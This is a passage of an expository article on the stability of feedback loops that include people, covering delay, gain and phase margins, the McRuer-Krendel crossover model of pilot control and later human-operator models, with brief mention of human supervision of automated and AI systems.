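# Stability of feedback loops that include people, from aircraft control to AI oversight

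## Feedback, delay and stability

A feedback loop measures what a system does, compares the result with what someone wanted, and uses the difference to correct the system's input. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots are feedback loops that consist entirely of machinery and software. Many other loops include a person, such as a pilot who holds an aircraft level, an operator who watches over an automated plant, or an engineer who approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. Any of these loops can enlarge the error it was meant to remove if the correction is too strong or comes too late. Engineers use control theory to predict when this will happen. Its standard methods assume components with fixed properties, so they need some modification when one component is a person.

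*Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) traces feedback to liquid-level regulators of more than 2,000 years ago and to the steam-engine governors of the 18th century, which Maxwell analysed in 1868. Much of the mathematics below grew out of work at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Harold Black introduced negative feedback into electronic circuits in 1927 and his colleagues Nyquist and Bode then studied why it worked. The theory came to include people through work on aviation. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes a talk that Wilbur Wright gave in 1901, two years before the first powered flight. Wright said that builders already had adequate wings and engines, and that the remaining obstacle was the "inability to balance and steer". McRuer and Krendel approached this problem by describing the pilot in the same mathematical terms as the aircraft,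 as one more component of the loop.

### A shower that responds late

*Introduction*, the first chapter of an engineering course on control, opens with a bather adjusting a shower, which involves every part of a feedback loop. The bather's hand in the stream is the sensor. The bather compares the water's temperature with the desired temperature, and the difference is the error. The bather turns the knob to change the mixture of hot and cold water entering the pipes. The shower, including its pipes, is the controlled system. If somebody flushes a toilet elsewhere in the house, the temperature changes independently of the knob, which engineers call a disturbance.

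The bather could instead turn the knob to a remembered position and wait, without using feedback. This is open-loop control, and it works only while the remembered position is right. It fails in winter, when the water supply is colder, and in an unfamiliar bathroom. Feedback works in all these cases because the bather can correct an error without knowing its cause.

*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes how a bather overcorrects because hot water takes time to travel through the pipes. The water feels cold, so the bather turns up the heat, and when nothing changes, turns it up further. The water then arrives far too hot, and the bather turns the knob back too far because the effect of this correction is also delayed. Each adjustment is in the right direction for the water the bather feels but may be in the wrong direction for the water already on its way.

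The gain is the size of the correction for a given size of error, so a bather with a high gain turns the knob a long way in response to slight discomfort. The delay is the time between an error appearing and the correction taking effect. A loop is stable if disturbances die out, or at least stay bounded, instead of growing. Too much gain or too much delay can make a loop unstable, and the two interact, so a gain that is harmless in a prompt loop may make a slow one unstable. In the University of Cambridge's *Process Control* experiment, engineering students work with a real shower heater. The experiment's aims include showing that raising the gain improves control "up to a point" and that delayed measurements can make the loop unstable.

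### One step of delay, worked in full

Suppose the bather adjusts the knob at regular intervals, and let x(k) be the error at step k, in degrees above the desired temperature. At each step the bather removes a fraction K of the error, so K is the gain. If the measurement is up to date, then

x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k) = (1 − K) x(k).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − K. The error shrinks if that factor is between −1 and 1, which means K is between 0 and 2. If K = 1, the error disappears in one step. If K is between 1 and 2, the bather overshoots each time, but by less and less.

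Now let the bather act on the previous measurement instead of the current one:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k−1).

The table shows both loops after a disturbance. The water was at the right temperature until step 0, when it jumped to 8 degrees too hot. In the delayed loop, nothing changes at step 1 because the loop is still using a reading from before the jump.

| Loop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
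| No delay, K = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| No delay, K = 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| No delay, K = 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| One-step delay, K = 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| One-step delay, K = 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| One-step delay, K = 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One-step delay, K = 1.5 | 8 | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 | 8 |

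With a gain of 1.5, the temperature settles quickly without the delay but diverges with it. The divergence starts at step 3 of the last row, when the water is already 4 degrees too cold but the bather, still working from the old reading of 8 degrees too hot, lowers it by another 12. By step 8 the error has reached −35.5.

We can find the exact limit by substituting x(k) = z^k, where z is the factor by which the error changes at each step. This gives z² − z + K = 0. The error dies out when both roots have a magnitude below 1. For K between 0 and 1/4, the roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error declines without oscillating. Above 1/4, the roots are complex with magnitude √K, and the error oscillates. The oscillation decays as long as √K is below 1, so the delayed loop settles only for K between 0 and 1. At K = 1, the roots have magnitude 1 and an angle of 60 degrees. The error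 therefore moves through a sixth of a cycle at each step, which produces the repeating six-step pattern in the table: 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0. This oscillation stays bounded but never dies out, and a disturbance that repeated at the same rhythm would make it grow.

So one step of delay halves the range of usable gains and slows correction within that range. The prompt loop can remove an error in a single step. The delayed loop can avoid overshoot only with a gain of 0.25 or less, and at 0.25 about a tenth of the error remains at step 6.

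Longer delays lower the upper limit on K. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* gives the general rule that, with a delay of d steps, the error dies out if and only if K lies between 0 and 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay and 1 with one step, as above, and falls to about 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten. Matsunaga credits the rule to earlier work, including Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), which appeared in a journal of population biology, a field where such delays are also common. Budd shows that when the correction acts continuously instead of in steps, the corresponding condition is that gain times delay stays below π/2.

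### Margins

A designer usually needs to know how far a loop is from instability as well as whether it is stable, because the numbers used in the calculation are never exactly right. The usual method is to work out how a sine wave would change after one trip around the loop. The wave returns larger or smaller, and late. Engineers express the delay as an angle called the phase lag, where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

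A lag of 180 degrees is dangerous because the error changes sign in half a cycle, so a correction that arrives that late adds to the error instead of opposing it. If the wave also returns at its original size, the oscillation sustains itself. Bechhoefer gives the condition for the onset of instability as a loop gain of 1 together with a lag of 180 degrees. The margins measure how far a loop is from meeting both conditions at the same frequency.

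The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the wave returns at its original size. Slower disturbances return larger, so in a stable loop the correction is strong enough to suppress them. The loop can do little about faster ones. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could have at the crossover frequency before the total reached 180 degrees. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before a wave with a lag of 180 degrees returned at its original size.

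In symbols, let L(ω) be the complex number by which one trip round the loop multiplies a wave of frequency ω, leaving out the change of sign that makes the correction oppose the error. Its magnitude |L(ω)| gives the change in size, and φ(ω) is the lag. Then

- the crossover frequency ωc satisfies |L(ωc)| = 1;
- the phase margin is 180° − φ(ωc);
- the gain margin is 1/|L(ωp)|, where ωp is the frequency at which φ(ωp) = 180°.

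The shower loop illustrates these definitions. Suppose K = 0.5 and a wave advances by an angle θ at each step. Without the delay, one trip round the loop multiplies the wave's size by K/(2 sin(θ/2)) and gives it a lag of 90° + θ/2. *Delay and delay margin*, a later chapter of the same course, explains that a pure delay adds lag in proportion to a wave's frequency without changing its size. Here one step of delay adds θ. The wave returns at its original size when θ ≈ 29°, so the crossover frequency is about one cycle every twelve steps. At that frequency the lag is about 104° without the delay and 133° with it, which leaves phase margins of 76° and 47°. The delayed loop's lag reaches 180° at θ = 60°, the same six-step cycle as before, where the wave returns at half its size. Its gain margin is therefore 2, meaning that the gain could double. Without the delay, the gain could rise fourfold.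 Both results agree with the limits on K of 1 with the delay and 2 without it from the direct calculation.

Bechhoefer's rule of thumb is to keep a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. The delayed shower at K = 0.5 only just passes. Engineers often give gain margins in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so a factor of 2 is about 6 decibels. According to *Stability margins*, another chapter of the course, the definitions of these margins are reliable provided that the loop is stable before it is closed and passes each of the two thresholds only once. The same chapter notes that a margin also allows for error in the model. This matters a good deal when one component is a person, whose gain and delay change with the task.

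### Stable at the wrong value

A loop is stable if its error settles, but the error can settle at a value other than zero. Suppose the bather's hand is cold from outdoors and the water feels b degrees warmer than it is. The prompt loop becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − K(x(k) + b). It is stable for the same gains as before, but it settles at x = −b, with the water b degrees too cold. No choice of K removes this error, and a higher gain (up to 1) only makes the water reach that temperature sooner.

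Even with a perfect sensor, some controllers stop short of the target. If the correction is proportional to the present error and does not accumulate, some error must remain to sustain it. Bechhoefer calls this proportional droop. In the simplest case, a controller with gain K settles at K/(1+K) of the target, so a gain of 4 reaches only 80 per cent of it. The droop disappears if the correction keeps building up for as long as there is an error. The shower bather does this without thinking, by leaving the knob where the last adjustment put it. Accumulating the correction also adds lag, which reduces the stability margin.

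A good stability margin is no evidence that a loop measures the right quantities or that it is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot hand that controls its position precisely but crushes a fragile object because nothing in the loop measures the contact force. It also distinguishes stability from safety, since a robot may converge on its goal as the theory predicts but pass through an obstacle on the way.

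### Four roles for a person

The person in the shower makes continuous corrections, as does a pilot holding a heading or a driver keeping to a lane. The person's response is therefore one of the factors in L(ω), and the delay includes their reaction time. McRuer and Krendel write Yp for the pilot and Yc for the aircraft, and define the crossover frequency by |Yp Yc| = 1, so it depends on both.

Automation changes the person's job. In the example in *Introduction*, a sensor replaces the bather's hand and a computer replaces the bather's judgement, so the person only chooses the temperature. A person is supervising if they also monitor the automation, approve or correct what it does, and take over when it fails. The supervisor closes a second, slower loop around the automatic one. The delay in this loop is the time needed to notice a problem, decide and intervene. When one person supervises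 many things, it also includes the time a problem waits for attention.

A person can also supply the signal a machine learns from. The automatic shower could, for example, record each time the bather overrides it and gradually change its settings to match. The bather would then be the sensor in a learning loop, and a consistent bias in the bather's judgement would act like the cold hand above, so the machine might settle stably on the wrong setting. The delay in this loop is the time between the bather's judgement and the resulting change in the machine's behaviour. It could be seconds, or months if the manufacturer updates the software twice a year.

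Finally, the machine may influence the person. A recommender system chooses what to show a viewer, records what the viewer watches and then chooses again, while the viewing itself may change the viewer's tastes. In this loop, the person is part of the controlled system. The loop can be stable and still keep someone in a pattern of behaviour they would not have chosen.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. The viewer responds to the recommender and trains it with the same clicks, and also supervises it by blocking a topic in the settings. A driver with a lane-keeping assistant steers through the bends, supervises on the straights, may provide data for the next version of the software, and gradually gets used to the help. The roles then affect one another. If months of assistance slow the driver's reactions, the delay in the steering loop grows, and a stability margin based on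 the earlier reactions is out of date.

For a loop with a known delay, MIT OpenCourseWare teaches designing the controller as if there were no delay, then checking how much phase margin the delay leaves. If that is too little, the designer reduces the lag at crossover or lowers the crossover frequency, and repeats the process. A person's gain and delay can't be looked up on a data sheet, so when the loop includes a person, the designer must first model that person. The designer then calculates the margin and looks for conditions that would eliminate it, such as an actuator reaching its limit or a sudden change in the task. Learning, supervision and influence are best considered after these steps, because each changes something that the earlier calculations hold fixed.

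## Why a person cannot be modelled as a fixed component

Calculating L(ω) relies on measuring the parts of a loop one at a time. An engineer can test a motor and a sensor separately and multiply the results, because neither part changes when it joins the loop. In 1930 W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, explained why this does not work for a pilot. A pilot who gets the best performance from one aircraft by moving the controls according to a certain law would adopt a different law in another aircraft, perhaps without noticing. Crowley and Skan thought the possible laws "too numerous for a general analysis". McRuer and Krendel, who quote this objection, add that the problem is even harder because a pilot's behaviour depends on many things besides the aircraft.

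The objection still holds as a description of pilots. Engineers made progress by measuring a separate law of human control for each task instead of searching for a single one. They later found a simple relation among the laws for different machines.

### Tustin's describing function

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, pioneered these measurements during the Second World War. He worked on power-driven guns, which a gun layer kept on a moving target by moving a handle. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*, Tustin lectured in 1942 on the company's methods for designing gun controls, which already used frequency response, the sine-wave treatment of a loop described above. He wanted to know whether the same calculation could include the gun layer. He hoped that, at least within the range that mattered in practice,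 handle movement would depend nearly linearly on error. The relationship was close enough to linear to be useful. After a delay, the layer moved the handle at a speed that depended on the error and on how fast the error was changing.

Tustin split the person's output into two parts. If e is the error the person sees and c is the movement of the control, then

c = Yp e + n.

Yp is the describing function, the linear component that represents the person, and n is the remnant, the part of the person's output that Yp does not explain. The equation is useful when n is small enough for Yp to predict most of what the person does. It is not in itself a finding about people, because any signal can be split this way. Yp holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, so a new input, display or machine may require a new Yp.

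Comparing a person's output with the error on the display does not reliably measure Yp in a closed loop, because that error partly results from the person's own earlier movements, which have come back through the machine. If the target stays still, for example, all the activity in the loop comes from the person's own noise. The error is then e = −Yc c, where Yc is the machine and c is the person's output, so the comparison gives c/e = −1/Yc, which is the machine's inverse and contains no information about the person. McRuer and Krendel describe this as perhaps the most common pitfall in the field. To avoid it, experimenters move the target in a known way and use only the parts of the error and the output that correlate with the target's motion. They usually build that motion from about ten sine waves. It looks random to the person, but the analyst knows which frequencies went in and can assign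 power at any other frequency to the remnant.

### Six machines and one law

McRuer and Krendel introduce the relation among these laws with recordings from six simulated machines. An analogue computer simulated each machine while the operator watched the error on a cathode ray tube and tried to hold it at zero by pressing a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. Five of the recordings come from one professional instructor pilot who had practised these tasks a great deal. The sixth, for the machine labelled K, comes from a relatively untrained non-pilot.

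In the labels, s means taking a rate of change, 1/s means accumulating over time, and e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds. K is now the gain of the machine, and Kp is the gain of the person. With K/s, the stick sets how fast the output moves, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. With K/s², the stick sets its acceleration.

| Controlled system | Practical case it resembles | What the operator's output followed | Delay |
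|---|---|---|---|
| K | Aircraft that holds whatever attitude the pilot commands | Accumulated error | 0.18 s (untrained non-pilot) |
| K/s | Heading of a car at low to moderate speed | Error | 0.14 s |
| K/[s(s/3 + 1)] | Bank angle of a conventional aircraft | Error plus some of its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| K/s² | Attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | Rate of change of error | 0.43 s |
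| K/(s − 2) | Heading of an aircraft that drifts into a spiral | Error | 0.07 s |
| K/[(s + 3)(s − 1.5)] | Pitch of an aircraft that is unstable in pitch | Error plus some of its rate of change | 0.20 s |

McRuer and Krendel found the delays by sliding one trace over another until they appeared to match. When the controlled system was K/s, the operator acted as a gain with a delay. When it was K/s², the operator responded to how fast the error was changing, which engineers call adding lead because it anticipates where the error is going. When it was K, the operator smoothed the error by accumulating it.

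Crowley and Skan would have expected this variety. The regularity appears when we multiply each person by the matching machine:

- for K/s, Kp e^(−τs) × K/s = Kp K e^(−τs)/s;
- for K/s², Kp s e^(−τs) × K/s² = Kp K e^(−τs)/s;
- for K, (Kp/s) e^(−τs) × K = Kp K e^(−τs)/s.

The three products have the same form, and so does the product for K/[s(s/3 + 1)]. The two machines that diverge when left alone give the same form at frequencies well above their rate of divergence. This is the crossover model:

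Yp Yc = ωc e^(−τs)/s.

Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1, turns the right-hand side into the L(ω) of the previous section. A wave of frequency ω comes back ωc/ω times as large and lags by 90 degrees plus the lag due to the delay. Its size is unchanged when ω = ωc, so ωc is the crossover frequency. The person and machine together behave like the bather in the continuous version of the shower, who turns the knob at a speed proportional to the error felt τ seconds ago.

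The model also predicts a person's tracking error. If the target moves with equal power at all frequencies up to ωi, and ωi is well below the crossover frequency ωc, the mean-square error is about (1/3)(ωi/ωc)² times the target's mean square. With ωi at 1 radian per second and ωc at 4.75, the typical error is about 12 per cent of the typical target motion.

Data from one pilot, fitted by eye, would be weak support for a general law. Experiments in 1965 by McRuer, Graham, Krendel and Reisener, who used the correlation method, provide better evidence. For K/s, their fits give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second (about three-quarters of a cycle per second) and a delay of 0.18 seconds. For K/s², they give 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds. The delay for K/(s − 2) was 0.13 seconds. These numbers differ from those in the table, but the three delays rank in the same order. McRuer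 and Krendel also show that different laboratories obtained similar curves for K, K/s and K/s².

The crossover model fits well only near the crossover frequency, and it fits the size of the returning signal better than its lag. Even the size may not follow the model closely when the equipment is unfamiliar. *The Feel System is an Extension of Both the Vehicle and Neuromuscular* (Bachelder and Aponso, 2021) reports a tracking test in which people used a gamepad to control position, rate, acceleration or the rate of change of acceleration. The model predicts that the returning signal will shrink tenfold for every tenfold rise in frequency. The measured slope at crossover differed significantly from this prediction in every case except rate control, the only one in which the person needs to add neither lead nor smoothing. People seem to have a limited ability to compensate, and the model is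 least accurate when the task requires the most compensation.

### Why people compensate, and what it costs

The crossover model describes the pair. To predict the person, we divide by the machine:

Yp = ωc e^(−τs)/(s Yc).

For a known machine and a trained operator, Crowley and Skan's unlimited supply of laws reduces to two unknown numbers, ωc and τ.

Elementary feedback theory explains why the operator has so little freedom. With K/s², the machine alone produces a lag of 180 degrees, so if the operator acted as a plain gain, any reaction time would make the loop unstable, however gently the operator moved the stick. Adding lead removes 90 degrees of that lag. With K, the machine adds no lag, but a plain gain large enough to make the error small would also return fast signals at more than their original size, and the delay would turn these into a growing oscillation. If the operator responds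 to the accumulated error instead, the loop has high gain for slow errors and low gain for fast ones. McRuer and Krendel state the general rule that a person chooses whatever compensation stabilises the loop and gives high gain at low frequencies.

Supplying lead lengthens the operator's delay. The same pilot's delay was 0.14 seconds with K/s and 0.43 seconds with K/s². Responding to the acceleration of the error, as a still more sluggish machine would require, adds more than half a second. McRuer and Krendel consider such control too tiring to keep up for long, and doubt that it is ever useful in an aircraft. Supplying lead also makes the operator's output noisier. The curves that McRuer and Krendel fit to the remnant imply that, when the operator must supply a large lead, noise power relative to the size of the error is about nine times as high at the lowest frequencies.

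In one experiment, the pilot had to control a second, unstable display while doing the main task. The second display became harder to control whenever the pilot kept the error on the main task below a set level, and easier whenever the error exceeded it, so the difficulty at which it settled measured the pilot's spare capacity. The results agreed closely with the pilots' ratings of how hard each machine was to fly. A pilot can therefore track acceptably with almost no spare capacity for an emergency, and the tracking record alone would not show this.

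Because the person supplies what the machine lacks, the machine's own stability does not determine whether the loop is stable. When K/(s − 2) governs the output, its deviation doubles every 0.35 seconds if nobody touches the stick, yet the instructor pilot held the output close to the target. Under K/s², the deviation does not grow exponentially, but with the same pilot in the loop the output showed a nearly periodic oscillation that was absent from the target's motion.

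Changing the machine also changes how the person behaves, sometimes in a way that cancels the effect the designer intended. If a designer halves the sensitivity of the controls to calm an oscillating loop, a practised pilot moves the stick twice as far and restores the old crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel treat this as one of the standard rules for predicting pilots' behaviour. A change that removes the pilot's need to add lead is much more effective. A damper that makes K/s² behave like K/s would have reduced the instructor pilot's delay by about two-thirds without any change to the pilot's nerves or muscles.

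A pilot takes time to cancel a change in the machine's gain. If that gain suddenly doubles, the loop's gain doubles too. With the 1965 figures for K/s, the product of gain and delay would rise from 0.86 to 1.71, past the limit of π/2 (about 1.57), and the loop would be unstable until the pilot adjusted.

### What varies when the machine stays the same

McRuer and Krendel sort the influences on a pilot into four groups. Task variables include the machine, the display and the motion of the target. Environmental variables include heat, vibration and noise. Procedural variables include the instructions and the order of trials, and pilot-centred variables include training, motivation and fatigue. A fixed component would respond to few of these. The crossover model represents the effects of many of them as changes in the crossover frequency ωc and the effective time delay τ, but some alter the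 form of the person's behaviour.

The noise a person adds to the loop, called the remnant, comes mainly from how the person processes the error. Comparisons of muscle signals with stick movements indicate that most of it arises before the muscles. It also grows and shrinks with the error, as we would expect if the person's gain and delay fluctuated from moment to moment, whereas noise from a faulty sensor would stay the same size. Some noise remains when the target stops moving, and this keeps small signals circulating in the loop for as long as someone is in active control. An analyst can treat the remnant as noise added to the display when calculating the average size of the error. This simplification is less reliable for predicting rare large errors, because the loop is closer to instability when the person's gain is unusually high or their delay is unusually long.

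Pressure changes a person's body as well as their decisions. People tense their muscles more when they track a faster-moving target, and their delay falls. McRuer and Krendel attribute most of this reduction to the tension. Their rule of thumb is that the delay falls by 0.08 seconds for each radian per second of target bandwidth, or by 0.2 seconds for a bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second. Bachelder and Aponso describe later experiments in which people tightened opposing muscles together. This stiffened the arm, which made it resist an unexpected push almost without delay and eliminated the overshoot afterwards. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that people did this more as a task demanded more precision, although the researchers had expected it to be too tiring. A stressed operator may therefore react faster than a relaxed one, at least for a while.

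Drugs, fatigue and other stresses can act in the opposite direction. Researchers measure these effects by having a person control a machine of the form K/(s − λ) and slowly raising λ, the rate of divergence, until the person loses control. This happens at roughly λ = 1/τ, where τ is the person's delay, so researchers can estimate the delay from the value of λ at that point. The test works because there is only one workable way for a person to control such a machine. Laboratories have used it to study alcohol, amphetamines, heat, noise and enforced bed rest.

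People vary more where the task gives them more freedom. With K/s and K/s², the same pilot's behaviour varied a good deal from run to run at low frequencies, where almost any gain is good enough, and very little near crossover, where a mistake would make the loop unstable. With an unstable machine, the variation nearly disappeared. Pilots also have consistent personal styles at low frequencies, such as when they choose to trim out a slow error. Many ignore errors they consider harmless, up to a limit that McRuer and Krendel call an indifference threshold. A person's gain may therefore be close to zero for small errors and substantial for large ones. An average over several people can hide all of these effects, and agreement between people in a demanding laboratory task doesn't show how much they will differ in an easy one.

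A person may also stop relying on feedback. If the display shows the target as well as the error, the operator can respond to the target directly and use the error only for small corrections. If the target repeats, the operator can learn the pattern. In tests with a single sine wave, people followed the target with almost no lag over a wide range of frequencies, which is impossible for someone who only reacts to errors after a delay. One person kept producing a similar wave after the display went blank. According to McRuer and Krendel, between about one and two cycles per second people have to stop correcting continuously because it would make them overshoot, and they make only occasional corrections to keep their rhythm from drifting. A stability calculation based on random targets does not apply to someone controlling in this way.

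### Other models of the person

The simplest extension of the crossover model describes the person separately from the machine and includes the muscles. Patel (2024), in *Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics*, gives a common form:

Yp = Kp × (TL s + 1)/(TI s + 1) × e^(−τs) × ωn²/(s² + 2ζ ωn s + ωn²).

TL sets the amount of lead and TI the amount of smoothing. The last factor represents the arm and hand as a damped spring with natural frequency ωn and damping ζ. The analyst chooses TL and TI so that the product with Yc follows the crossover law, then estimates the delay and the gain. This is a simplified version of McRuer and his colleagues' precision model. It covers a wider range of frequencies but has more parameters to estimate. It does not show where in the body the compensation happens. McRuer placed it in the processing of what the pilot sees, whereas Ronald Hess, who developed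 a rival "structural" model, placed it in the pilot's sense of their own limb movements.

David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison took a different approach in 1970 with the optimal control model. They assumed that a trained person does as well as possible within human limits. In the model, the person receives a delayed and noisy view of the display. An estimator that contains a model of the machine works out the machine's most likely state, a predictor makes up for the delay, and a set of gains turns the result into a movement. The gains minimise a cost, which for a simple tracking task is the average of

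e² + g (du/dt)²,

where u is the control movement and g is the penalty for moving the control quickly.

The optimal control model has a clear advantage when a pilot watches several instruments and moves several controls, because it calculates the best use of all of them together. With the crossover model, the analyst would have to guess which signals the pilot connects to which control. In simple tasks, both models give much the same behaviour near crossover. The optimal control model also scales its observation noise with the size of the error, which matches the finding for human noise. Its weakness is that it relies on many quantities nobody can observe directly. Different combinations of noise, delay and goal can produce nearly the same movements, so a good fit to a tracking record is weak evidence that the person has those limits or pursues that goal. The model also assumes that the person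 has an accurate internal model of the machine, so it applies only to people who know the machine well.

Both of these models treat the person as acting continuously. In the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people instead make separate corrections, about two a second. In later versions of this idea, known as intermittent control, a person carries out a planned movement and makes a new plan only when the error differs enough from what they expected, rather than at regular intervals.

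The tracking data are evidence against sampling at a fixed rate, which would add sharp lines to the spectrum of the remnant, because experimenters found a smooth spectrum. The data do not exclude a trigger that fires at irregular times, since that could produce a smooth spectrum. With K/s², people do move the stick in pulses, and the stick positions cluster around two values instead of one. An intermittent controller might do this, but Hess had another explanation, which Bachelder and Aponso summarise. To judge how fast such a machine is moving, the pilot must keep a running total of past stick forces, and a few pulses are easier to add up than a continuously varying force. The case for intermittent models is strongest in ordinary flying, where a pilot may leave the controls alone until the aircraft has strayed from where it should be. McRuer and Krendel themselves suggest using discrete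 models there.

None of these models, in its basic form, explains how someone changes from one way of controlling to another. Patel notes that most research on manual control concerns machines with constant properties, and that only a few experiments have identified pilots' behaviour while the machine changes. Such experiments are rare partly because people finish adapting before the usual frequency measurements have enough data. Van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, cites earlier research in which people adapted to a sudden change within two to five seconds, and the measurements need steady behaviour for longer than that.

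Van Ham tested an older model of those few seconds, in which a person detects the change, identifies the new machine and then adjusts their control. The model assumes that the person detects the change when the error and its rate of change cross fixed limits. Six trained people tracked a target in a simulator at Delft and pressed a button when they noticed that the machine had changed. Only 1 per cent of the button presses agreed with the model's limits, which its creators had derived from a different aircraft. Van Ham got more realistic detection times by setting the threshold at about four times the standard deviation of the error signals before the change. With only six participants the exact factor is uncertain, but a relative threshold makes sense, because a person accustomed to large errors needs a still larger error to notice that something is wrong.

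Another thesis from Delft, also called *Adaptive Manual Control* (Jakimovska, 2022), tested an adaptive model by Hess on recordings of people whose machine switched between K/s and K/s². The model compares current tracking with normal tracking and adjusts the pilot's gains when performance deteriorates. After Jakimovska added a human reaction delay and fitted the gains to each participant, the model reproduced some of the changes from K/s to K/s², but it adapted only for participants whose crossover frequency before the change was above 0.9 radians per second. It failed for changes from K/s² to K/s because the machine became easier to control, so performance did not trigger an adjustment. The participants still changed their behaviour, so growing error is not the only thing that causes people to adapt. A model that adapts only when error grows will miss what people do when their task becomes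 easier. This is also a limitation for pilot models meant to work alongside adaptive controllers.

### Where the crossover model fails

Most of the measurements behind the crossover model come from pilots or skilled simulator operators, all of them men, who were well trained, highly motivated and giving one task their full attention. McRuer and Krendel warn that these figures are close to the best a pilot can do, with higher crossover frequencies and shorter delays than are usual in flight. The model fits beginners less well. Their gain rises and their delay falls with practice, so measurements taken on the first day soon become inaccurate. They may also fail to supply the lead that a machine requires, and the loop then does not have the form of the crossover model.

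A sudden event breaks the model's assumption of steady conditions. The describing function averages the pilot's behaviour over at least several seconds, so it cannot show what a pilot does in the first second after a failure. McRuer and Krendel use separate models for abrupt manoeuvres, in which the pilot first makes a large, practised movement and returns to ordinary feedback near the end. They acknowledge that the rules pilots follow when switching between these modes are poorly understood.

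When a person has several tasks, how they divide their attention affects the loop's behaviour. A pilot who looks from one instrument to another sees each error only some of the time, which adds noise and lowers the effective gain. Each added task also reduces spare capacity. In the rule that McRuer and Krendel favour, the fractions of capacity left by each task are multiplied, so two tasks that would each leave 70 per cent leave 49 per cent together, and four leave 24 per cent.

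The model is least useful when a person deliberates. Its delays of a few tenths of a second apply to someone who can see the error and immediately knows which way to move. Somebody who reads a report, asks a colleague and then decides whether to stop a process may still be closing a feedback loop with a measurable delay. But the size of the error may be a matter of opinion, the only available responses may be "stop" and "continue", and the delay may vary tenfold from one case to the next. The tracking data give no reason to expect that such a person will adjust their gain to keep the crossover frequency constant when the process changes.

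## Calculating the stability margin and widening it

For a trained person who steers continuously, the crossover model reduces the stability calculation to two numbers, the crossover frequency ωc and the delay τ. A designer can take both from measurements on a similar machine and calculate how much the gain or delay could increase before the loop became unstable. Comparing ways to improve the machine is harder, because the person also responds to each change.

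### The π/2 condition

The calculation starts from the crossover model, with s replaced by jω:

L(ω) = ωc e^(−jωτ)/(jω).

The stability condition follows in three steps.

1. A wave of frequency ω returns ωc/ω times its original size, with a total lag of π/2 + ωτ radians.
2. The lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, at the frequency ωp = π/(2τ).
3. At ωp the wave returns ωc/ωp = 2ωcτ/π times its original size. Disturbances die out if this number is below 1, so the loop is stable when

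ωc τ < π/2.

This is the same limit as for the bather who adjusts the shower continuously. The margins follow from their definitions:

- the gain margin is π/(2ωcτ);
- the phase margin is π/2 − ωcτ radians;
- the extra delay that would make the loop unstable is π/(2ωc) − τ.

The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses a total delay of 0.3 seconds, including the lags of both pilot and aircraft, for an aircraft with excellent handling. With that delay, the crossover frequency must stay below 5.2 radians per second for the loop to remain stable. A person working at 3.5 radians per second has a gain margin of 1.5 and a phase margin of 30 degrees. An extra 0.15 seconds of delay, for example from a slow display or a data link, would remove the whole margin.

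The formula for ωp also helps diagnose a loop that is already oscillating. One cycle at ωp lasts 2π/ωp, which is four times the delay. If the person in the example raised their gain until the loop oscillated, each cycle would last about 1.2 seconds. If extra delay caused the oscillation instead, each cycle would last about 1.8 seconds.

Bechhoefer's rule of thumb is a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 45 degrees. In the crossover model, both correspond to ωcτ = π/4, which gives a crossover frequency ωc of 2.6 radians per second for a delay τ of 0.3 seconds. The wider margin makes tracking less accurate. By the one-third law for tracking error, the typical error of a person following a target with a bandwidth of 1 radian per second would rise from 16 to 22 per cent of the target's typical motion. McRuer and Krendel show that ωcτ must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, to avoid an oscillatory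 response altogether. Here that would limit the crossover frequency to 1.2 radians per second, which is too low for this target.

People in demanding tasks do not keep to the rule of thumb. According to the National Research Council, a pilot tracking precisely typically has a gain margin of about 1.5 and a phase margin of perhaps 25 degrees. The 1965 measurements for K/s² are almost the same, at 1.5 and 29 degrees. In McRuer and Krendel's rules, the phase margin shrinks as the target slows down and approaches zero when the target hardly moves. A person holding something nearly still may therefore have less phase margin than one chasing a moving target, although the errors are smaller.

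If a designer adds margin, the person may use it to track more accurately by raising their gain. The range of gains a machine allows is therefore a better measure of its quality than the margin at one operating point.

### Two aircraft that differ in lag

The National Research Council compares two sets of aircraft dynamics that pilots evaluated in flight. They differ mainly in that one has much more lag at high frequencies. The comparison treats the pilot as a pure gain with no delay, so the frequency at which the lag reaches 180 degrees depends only on the aircraft. This assumption is reasonable for an oscillation already under way, because people can follow a regular wave almost without lag.

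| | Less lag | More lag |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at which the lag reaches 180° | 6.17 rad/s | 3.54 rad/s |
| Bandwidth (where the lag reaches 135°) | 3.03 rad/s | 2.14 rad/s |
| Phase delay | 0.054 s | 0.19 s |
| Pilots' handling ratings | 2, 2, 3 | 8, 10, 8 |
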